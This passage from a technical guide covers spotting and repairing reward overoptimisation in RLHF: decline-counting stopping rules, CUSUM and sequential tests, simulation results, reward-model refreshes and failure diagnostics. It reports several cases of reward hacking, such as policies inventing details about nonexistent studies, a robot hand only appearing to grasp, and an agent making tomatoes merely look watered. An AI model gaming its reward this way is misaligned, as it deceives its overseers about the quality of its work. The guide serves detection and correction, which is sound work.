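The simplest rule based on gold alone is to stop when the score has fallen at k checks in a row. Its delay is easy to work out if the scores have no noise. Suppose the gold peak comes between check 10 and check 11. Check 12 must be lower than check 11, because both come after the peak. Check 11 may or may not be lower than check 10, depending on where the peak falls between them. The first decline therefore comes at check 11 or 12, and the kth comes at check 10 + k or 11 + k. The delay after the peak is then

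between k − 1 and k + 1 checking intervals

If the curve is roughly symmetrical around its peak, the delay is within half an interval of k.

If d grows in proportion to training steps and the developer checks at intervals of one-tenth of the peak distance, a run with k = 2 stops between 1.1 and 1.3 times the peak distance. By then, the policy has lost about 0.5% to 4% of its peak gain. With k = 3, it loses about 2% to 7%.

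Real scores are less tidy. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their weaker judge, with checks every 50 steps from step 200, the HealthBench score fell at steps 250 and 300, so a rule with k = 2 would have stopped the run at step 300. Using the panel as the gold evaluator instead would have stopped the run 150 steps later, at step 450, because the panel's scores for the same policy dipped at step 300, recovered at step 350 and then fell twice.

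### The EvalStop simulation

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on a simulated cloud platform that runs many companies' training jobs. EvalStop ends a job after two consecutive declines in its evaluation score, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs. It doesn't retrain a reward model, so the results apply to detecting decline, not to the benefit of retraining.

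The researchers simulated 200 jobs on 64 processors and repeated the simulation with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs, and the rest were simpler kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it kept rising apart from noise. The researchers compared EvalStop with a rule that stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point and one that stopped a job when its training loss levelled off.

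| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (50% or 65% of the run) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimising, and recall is the share of overoptimising jobs that the rule stopped. The loss rule's precision was no higher than that of stopping every RLHF job. The paper describes the 64.5% as the share of healthy RLHF runs stopped, but a rule that stops every RLHF job must stop all the healthy ones. The figure is possible only if the total also includes the simpler jobs, which that rule never stops. On healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's false-positive rate would be about 2.3%.

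EvalStop cut the share of computing time spent on jobs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%, and jobs finished 9% sooner on average. When the researchers raised the share of RLHF runs that overoptimised from 20% to 80%, EvalStop's precision rose from 89% to 99%.

The choice of k, the number of declines required to stop a job, made a large difference. Requiring one decline stopped 127 jobs, although only about 92 were overoptimising. Requiring two stopped 93 jobs, three stopped 57, four stopped 2 and five stopped none. The delay formula explains why large values failed. Checks came every 15% of the run, so four declines would take at least 45% of the run after the peak, but a peak 55–75% of the way through leaves at most 45%.

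More frequent checks helped for the same reason. With k = 2, checking every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time. Checking every 15% saved 9.9%, and every 30% saved only 0.7%.

Noise had a more gradual effect. If the evaluation score is a win rate, its noise depends on the number of labels, and the third row of this table corresponds to 100 labels per check.

| Standard deviation of noise | Equivalent win-or-lose labels per check | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
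|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 40 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results are probably too optimistic for real training. The simulated falls were about as large as the 17-point fall in the science rubric run, but at least three times the 3-point fall in medicine. Zhang and colleagues say replaying real training records is the main validation still missing.

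A more serious problem is that the simulated healthy runs kept improving, whereas gold reward in a real run often levels off. Suppose the true gold score is flat and each measurement has independent noise. Three successive scores then have a one-in-six chance of showing two declines in a row, because all six orderings are equally likely. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77% if the rule requires two consecutive declines (k = 2), 23% with k = 3 and 4% with k = 4. Stopping on a plateau doesn't harm the policy, but a developer who mistakes the plateau for a decline may retrain the reward model too readily.

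### Looking many times without raising false alarms

Formal tests have the same problem if the developer repeats them. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 95% chance of avoiding one. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The true figure is usually lower, because checks that share prompts or a reference policy are not independent, but it is still well above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks. With 20 checks, this limits each one to a 0.25% false-alarm rate and raises the number of labels needed for the head-to-head check from 600 to about 1,280.

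That correction tests each check in isolation, so several small falls in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds them up. The developer saves a good earlier copy of the policy and at each check measures how far the current policy has fallen below it, in standard errors. Calling this z, the running total is

S_now = max(0, S_before + z − 0.5)

The developer stops when S exceeds 4. For example, falls of 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors bring S to 1.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, so the fourth check stops the run. None of these falls would be significant on its own in an ordinary 5% test, which requires 1.645 standard errors.

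Subtracting 0.5 each time makes the total drift back to zero when the policy hasn't got worse. With these standard settings, false alarms come about once in 336 checks, or in roughly 6% of runs with 20 checks. A steady fall of one standard error takes about eight checks to detect, and a fall of two takes about three. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. The developer should score the saved copy again on new prompts at each check, because reusing the high score it was chosen for would make every later policy seem to have got worse. Zhang and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative to counting declines but did not test it.

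A sequential test can keep the false-alarm rate below 5% however often the developer looks. One version works like a bet:

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. Have the current policy and a saved earlier copy answer a new prompt, and ask the gold evaluator which answer is better.
3. Multiply the total by 1.1 if the earlier copy wins, or by 0.9 if the current policy wins.
4. Stop the run if the total ever reaches 20.

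If the current policy is at least as good as the earlier copy, the total can't grow on average, because 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 20 to one in 20.

If the earlier copy's true win rate is 55.1%, the total reaches 20 after about 575 comparisons on average, close to the 600 needed for one ordinary test. The developer can spread these comparisons over several checks. At a 60% win rate, the total reaches 20 after about 200. Below 52.5%, the total tends to shrink, so this version of the rule will usually miss a very small fall. With a smaller multiplier, the rule would detect such a fall but take longer.

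The guarantee covers only one saved copy. Switching to a better copy starts a new total and adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. A developer who expects to use three copies can raise the limit from 20 to 60, which increases the average number of comparisons from 575 to about 790. New prompts are also essential, because repeated prompts tend to give the same winner.

### Gold scores that fall and then recover

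Stopping when gold reward falls is a mistake if it would have recovered. Khalaf and colleagues found some cases of such a recovery, which they call reward grokking, in best-of-n selection. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes flipping 25% of the labels, then selected from up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some of the reward models trained on noisy labels, gold reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose suddenly at larger n. They leave the cause for future work.

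The theorem allows gold reward at most one turning point, so a curve that recovers must have been falling from the start. If the gold score rose clearly before it fell, the developer can be somewhat more confident that it won't recover, although the theorem has exceptions and covers selection, not training. If the score falls from the first check, the developer can look at the pilot's best-of-n curve for larger n before giving up on the reward model. A recovery there would be only weak evidence that the score would also recover in a reinforcement learning run.

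A more common problem is an apparent recovery small enough to be noise. For example, the panel's dip at step 300 of the medical run was only 0.01. A developer can save every checkpoint and continue training while collecting more gold labels, unless a known exploit is spreading quickly.

### When a trigger is worth more than a schedule

No published experiment seems to have compared a fixed schedule with a gold-based trigger for retraining a language model's reward model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) reports the closest comparison, on a model that predicts flight delays. It measured F1, which combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model predicted.

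| Retraining rule | F1 | Share of checks with an update |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten batches | 0.172 | 9.9% |
| Data drift above a limit three times in a row | 0.155 | 11.5% |
| Learned policy that weighs accuracy against cost | 0.207 | 1.6% |

The simple trigger performed slightly worse than the schedule and updated more often. The performance difference is small compared with the variation between random seeds, and all three versions predicted delays with a balanced accuracy barely better than chance. The trigger also responded to changes in the data rather than to a gold score. The result is still a useful warning that a trigger isn't automatically better than a schedule.

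The expected costs depend mostly on how much the peak varies between runs. A trigger is worthwhile when

V × (loss with schedule − loss with trigger) > cost of checks + cost of false alarms + cost of extra training

where V is what the developer would pay for the whole gain available from this reward model, and each loss is a share of that gain. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come at step 150, 300 or 450, a spread similar to the one estimated earlier for the onset of hacking. On the reinforcement learning curve, refreshing at step 300 every time would lose 15% of the gain on average. The best fixed point is around step 225, which loses 10%. A trigger that lets the developer return to a saved copy within 20% of the peak loses about 2%, so it saves 8% of V.

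Fifteen checks of 600 labels would cost about $430 with Claude Fable 5.2 or $12,900 with ordinary raters. If a refresh needs 10,000 ordinary labels, a 5% chance of an unnecessary refresh adds about $710 to the expected cost. The trigger would pay for itself if V is more than about $14,000 with the AI judge, or $170,000 with ordinary raters, not counting the extra training steps.

If the peak varied only between steps 240 and 360, a fixed refresh at step 290 would lose 1.4% on average, and the trigger would save nothing. A fixed schedule is therefore a good choice when earlier runs with the same settings peaked at similar points. A schedule also makes regular work for labellers easier to arrange. A trigger is better for new tasks, new reward models and any run where the peak is hard to predict.

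### A combined rule

Most developers can combine cheap routine checks with a stricter test before retraining the reward model. Suppose a pilot run peaked at step 300 and 20 nats, and the developer has an AI gold judge for the routine checks and human raters for the stricter test.

1. At steps 50, 100 and 150, and every 30 steps after that, have the AI judge compare 300 of the policy's answers with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. Count known shortcuts in every batch.
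2. Run a confirmation test if gold falls at two checks in a row while proxy reward rises, or if the use of a known shortcut doubles between checks. If a shortcut caused the test, pause training until the result arrives. Run a test at step 390 in any case.
3. For each confirmation test, have people compare the current policy with the saved copy that had the best gold score, on 1,000 new prompts. If the saved copy wins at least 538 times, stop the run, return to that copy and begin a refresh.
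4. If it wins fewer, continue training. Allow no more than five confirmation tests in a run.
5. Stop at step 450 or 45 nats, whichever comes first, even without an alarm. If gold is still rising, set a new limit. If it has levelled off, refresh only if a new reward model is likely to improve the policy enough to justify the cost.

The routine checks would cost about $190 with Claude Fable 5.2. They will sometimes raise false alarms, but each one leads only to a confirmation test, which costs about $1,430 with ordinary raters or $8,930 with skilled ones. Each confirmation test has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a decline, so the chance of at least one such error in five tests is at most 5%.

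A confirmation test has an 80% chance of detecting a decline when the saved copy's true win rate is 55.1%. In the illustrative run, that corresponds to losing about 7–10% of the peak gain. If the main run also peaked at step 300, it would lose that much around steps 420 to 440. The test at step 390 might therefore miss the decline, so the rule also needs the limit at step 450. These thresholds come from calculation, and nobody has tested the combined rule in a training run.

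## Carrying out the refresh and checking that it worked

A refresh can fail even when it was needed. The new labels may contain the same mistakes as the old ones, or the policy may have changed too much to benefit from a better reward model. Most of the direct evidence on how to avoid these problems comes from small models, so several of the steps below are based on reasoning rather than tests.

### The steps after an alarm

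1. Confirm the decline with a second gold sample on new prompts, unless the trigger already included one.
2. Stop training and go back to the saved copy with the best gold score. Keep the overoptimised copy too, because its answers show what the reward model gets wrong.
3. Choose new prompts and set aside a random part of them as the next held-out set.
4. Have both copies answer the remaining prompts, and have people or a trusted judge compare the answers.
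5. Train a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, old and new.
6. Before training the policy, check that the new reward model ranks current answers better than the old one did.
7. Choose where the policy restarts, and resume training.
8. Reset the baseline for the next trigger.

The wine-stain example shows why answers from both copies are useful. The reward model's error was to rate page-long answers above paragraph-long ones. Random pairs contain one of each 24% of the time when both answers come from the late policy, and 20% of the time when both come from the middle stage, where gold reward was highest. This rises to 43% when each pair has one answer from each stage.

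A confirmation test that compares the current policy with a saved copy produces such pairs, and the developer can reuse them for training. But if all the new pairs compare these two policies, the reward model could learn to penalize anything the current policy does more often, including good behavior. Adding some pairs in which both responses come from the same policy reduces this risk.

### How many comparisons retraining needs

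Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. This threshold was not noticeably lower for larger reward models, although they generally improved faster above it. The team adds that the similar thresholds contradict some of its other internal findings. At the prices used earlier, 2,000 comparisons would cost about $2,860 with ordinary raters or $17,860 with skilled ones.

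The threshold applies to the whole training set, so a developer who keeps the old comparisons has probably passed it already. It also varies with the set-up. Wolf and colleagues trained some of their reward models on only 1,000 instructions, with one pair of answers each, and those models still helped the policy.

### What the formula predicts for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to repeated refreshes. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k rounds of d/k, with a new reward model for each. One round then gains

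(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k))

Since ln(d/k) is ln d − ln k, the k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

A single round over the same distance would gain d(α − β ln d), so the refreshes add βd ln k. In the illustrative run, with β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, one round gains 1.79 standard deviations, two gain 3.04 and four gain 4.28.

This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as good a guide near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy. It also assumes that distances add when measured as d, the square root of KL distance. Two rounds of 4.48 would then take the policy to a d of 8.96, or a KL distance of 80 nats.

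The formula can't hold for very large k. Splitting the illustrative run into 20 rounds would give each only 0.05 nats, and the single-round formula is unreliable at distances that small. Gao and colleagues warn that it must break down below some minimum distance, which they did not measure. They also point out that refreshing leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't correct the random errors that make the proxy overstate every gain.

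The result is simpler if the developer runs each round to its own peak instead of dividing up a fixed distance. Each round then covers d* and gains βd*, so

total gain = kβd*

In the illustrative run, four such rounds would gain 7.17 standard deviations, and the policy would end 321 nats from where it started. The total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, k.

### What happened over four rounds

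Wolf and colleagues tested repeated refreshes on a policy with 410 million parameters. Their reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator. In each of four rounds, the policy from the previous round answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold evaluator chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then trained the policy for a fixed 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly all the experiments with eight random seeds and one with four.

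Refreshing the reward model helped. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at large distances for policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model. For most methods, though, the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The team tested three ways of using the comparisons from different rounds. Pooling them all worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest batch did worse, and a mixed sample the size of one batch did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. The mixed sample was as varied as the pool but only a quarter of its size by the fourth round, so the pool's advantage probably came mainly from having more labels.

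Another option tested was combining the reward models themselves. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the newest one alone. By round four, averaging the larger models' scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling. This could help a developer who still has the old reward models but can no longer use the old labels.

The flattening doesn't fit the prediction that total gain grows in proportion to k, but these experiments aren't a clean test of it. In the best set-up, every round started from the original model, so the distances didn't accumulate. Later rounds could help only because the reward model had improved, whereas the formula assumes no such improvement. In another set-up, each round continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula requires, but training didn't stop at the gold peak. Under the single-round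 formula, a round that runs to three times its peak distance leaves the policy worse than it was at the start of the round.

Repeated refreshing may not converge, either. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem showing that repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model produce only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often doesn't meet that condition.

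### Where the policy should restart

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points. The last row of this table is an obvious fourth, which they did not test.

| Restart from | What happened | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned policy | Most reliable results | Training has to regain earlier progress |
| Latest policy | Overoptimised again in round two, and average gold reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four | Keeps the exploits |
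| Mixture of the weights from the start and end of the last round | Improved steadily but did not catch up with the original-policy restarts | Did not rescue badly overoptimised runs |
| Best saved checkpoint | Not tested | May already contain the start of an exploit |

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the latest policy partly to a loss of variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy gives. If a policy writes good paragraphs 15% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 73% chance of including one. If the share has fallen to 0.1%, the chance is below 1%, and even a perfect reward model would rarely have a good paragraph to reward.

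Raising the alarm early helps because the policy still gives varied answers near the peak, so a new reward model can correct it and training can keep most of its gains. After a long period of overoptimisation, the developer may have to discard the latest policy and repeat much of the training. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for developers who don't restart from the original policy.

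Saved checkpoints make a late alarm less damaging, but even the checkpoint with the highest gold reward may have the problem. In the wine-stain example, pages had already gone from 5% to 20% of answers by that point. A reasonable default is to restart from the best checkpoint after an early alarm and from the original policy after a late one. If the budget allows, the developer can train briefly from both and compare the gold scores.

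### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are usually the most expensive part of a refresh. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid them by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons with different weights. If A and B are the two answers in a comparison, its weight is

(p_now(A) / p_start(A)) × (p_now(B) / p_start(B))

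Comparisons between answers that the policy now gives more often therefore count for more. In the wine-stain example, the late policy gives a paragraph 0.6 times as often as the starting policy and a page 16 times as often, so a comparison between the two gets a weight of 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. These comparisons made up 2.5% of the original pairs. After weighting, they make up 24%, the same share as in a fresh sample from the late policy.

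The drawback is that a few labels can dominate. Of 1,000 original pairs, about 25 compare a paragraph with a page and would have 24% of the total weight. Another two or three compare two pages and would have 64%. Weights for real answers can be even more uneven, because the ratios multiply over hundreds of tokens.

To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A weight of one million then becomes 1.014, so most comparisons count almost equally.

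The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and retrained the proxy after every 100,000 training samples. With three stages of training, the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the policy. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the share was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over three seeds. On chatbot prompts, the gain was only about 3 points.

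Much of this improvement may have come from moving the KL penalty's reference point rather than from the new weights. The method moves the reference at each stage, so the penalty keeps the policy close to where the current stage began instead of close to the original policy. In a test with one seed, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving only the reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The new reference therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in that test.

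A developer could try moving the reference before paying for labels, but only if gold reward has levelled off because the penalty is limiting the policy. If gold reward is already falling, a weaker constraint would probably make it fall faster.

Reweighting also requires the probabilities that the original policy gave to the labelled answers, so it doesn't work directly on comparisons from an unknown model. It can't add information about an exploit that never appeared in the old answers. One of the study's baselines used new answers, but with synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four settings, although in summarisation it also trained on a third fewer samples.

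### Correcting the reward instead of replacing it

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the original reward and learns a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

The method learns g from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates people. It penalises changes to the reward when the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. When the original ranking was wrong, the method favours lowering the worse option's reward over raising the better one's. This suits overoptimisation, where the usual error is overrating an answer. A length penalty is a simple handwritten correction of the same kind.

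The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 361 to 6,241 simulated preferences per round. After two corrections, the method did better than every alternative in three tasks and tied with the best alternative in the fourth, traffic control. Without the additional penalties, it was less stable and did worse.

The fourth task shows why comparisons with another policy matter. An agent had to water tomatoes, but it could also visit a sprinkler that made them all look watered, and the original reward did not distinguish between watering them and making them look watered. An alternative method that compared only the current policy's own attempts learned to value the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler and never explored the rest. Labels for a language model's outputs could be just as narrow if every new pair came from an overoptimised policy.

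This evidence is weaker for language models than the reweighting results, because none of the tasks involved text and each experiment had only three seeds. The repair also started from a human-written reward function, whereas a language model's reward model is learned entirely from data and may have many small errors. A theorem in the paper guarantees that the repaired policy, once it stops changing, will be at least as good as the reference, but the proof assumes error-free preferences.

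### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

Whichever repair the developer chooses, the next training run is expensive. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang and colleagues estimate how a policy will respond before that run begins. They sample 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. The predicted change in any feature, such as length, is

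predicted change = κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

Here κ depends on the amount of training, and the covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The covariance is −20, so the policy's answers should get shorter. The GRPO algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so when using it, the developer first divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation for that prompt.

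The researchers fixed their forecasts before training 54 policies on reward models they had deliberately changed, for example by scoring headers higher. They excluded two of the eight changes because answers became extremely long. For the other six, the forecasts agreed across starting policies for 20 shifts in formatting and similar features, and they got the direction of all 20 right. The forecasts also explained 82% of the shift in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps.

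They then replaced the original reward model with three better ones, which is closer to a refresh. The forecasts were correct for all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the change without refitting κ. Length and formatting increased under all three models, as predicted, and gold reward also rose early in training. An increase in length after a refresh is therefore not enough to conclude that the refresh failed.

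With gold scores for the same 3,200 answers, the developer can also use gold reward as the feature. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecasts correctly predicted that gold reward would rise and the proxy–gold gap would shrink under all three upgrades. They also ranked the upgrades correctly, and the order was the same at step 200.

The forecasts were less reliable for the deliberate changes. At first they ranked the six changes by their effect on the gap almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the order had largely reversed (−0.77). The reversal was linked to changes that lowered the score for headers, after which policies moved further from their starting point. A short trial run would have given the same wrong order as the forecasts. The researchers recommend recalculating the covariance at a later checkpoint, particularly after a change that penalises something the policy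 does often.

All these tests used one 1.7-billion-parameter policy, with other reward models as the gold evaluators. The method can reject a new reward model that would immediately lower gold reward, but it can't predict where gold reward will next peak.

### Resetting the baseline

The developer should standardise the new reward model's scores on the starting policy's saved answers, as with the old one. The gold scale can stay the same if the gold evaluator hasn't changed.

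New held-out prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the restarted policy needs a new baseline gold score on them before training resumes. Any running total in the trigger also resets to its starting value, which adds another chance of a false alarm.

The developer should record two KL distances, one from the original policy and one from the restart point. The second lets the developer compare rounds. Ackermann and colleagues also reset the optimiser's stored state and the network that predicts future reward, because both had adapted to the old reward model. In their one-seed test, this reset alone hardly changed the result.

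### Signs that the refresh has failed

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The new reward model ranks current answers no better than the old one | Too few labels, or very noisy ones | Collect more labels and check a sample with skilled raters |
| Proxy and gold rewards both stay flat | The policy's answers have become too similar | Restart from an earlier copy |
| Proxy rises but gold does not recover | The new labels miss the exploit | Label more answers that use it |
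| The gap reopens at the same KL distance from the restart | The new reward model has learned the old fault | Look for the fault in the old labels, the raters and the choice of prompts |
| Both rewards rise, but experts or users object | The gold evaluator or the specification is wrong | Replace the evaluator or rewrite its instructions |

The refresh has not failed if the gap reopens later than it did in the previous round, since Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds. If the gap reopens at the same distance, the refresh has probably changed little.

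*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case in which old labels preserved an unwanted bias that RLHF made more common in a policy's answers. Before each round after the first, the researchers had the best policy write four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. They then trained a new reward model on the old and new labels together and restarted from the initial policy. This procedure is close to the one that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

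The bias grew about as quickly in rounds two and three as in round one. It slowed in round four and was largely under control only in round five, after GPT-4.1 had ranked 40,960 answers. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the falling share of bias in the pooled data. The policies with less bias also improved less in win rate. Pooling is therefore a poor default when the old labels contain the fault. Correcting or removing those labels may work faster than adding enough new ones to outnumber them.

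The choice of prompts can cause a similar failure. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, with preference pairs from the same pool. Neither reward model checked facts. When asked about studies, laws and companies that did not exist, policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details 97–100% of the time. Those trained against the Llama-based model did so 17–30% of the time, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

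Changing the reward model had replaced one fault with another. The training prompts rarely included false premises or unanswerable questions, so more labels on similar prompts would probably not have fixed either fault. A refresh after such a failure needs some prompts where inventing an answer is clearly wrong and some where refusing to answer is clearly wrong.

Sometimes the labels are consistent but don't reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More judgements of the same kind would reward the same trick. The raters would need better evidence, such as a view from another angle.

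When the cause is unclear, the developer can have experts judge the 100 or so answers on which the new reward model and the gold evaluator disagree most, without showing them either score or the rubric. If the experts mostly agree with the gold evaluator, the reward model needs better training data. If they mostly agree with the reward model, the gold evaluator is probably at fault, and the alarm may have been false. If they can't agree with one another, the developer has to decide what counts as a good answer before buying more labels.
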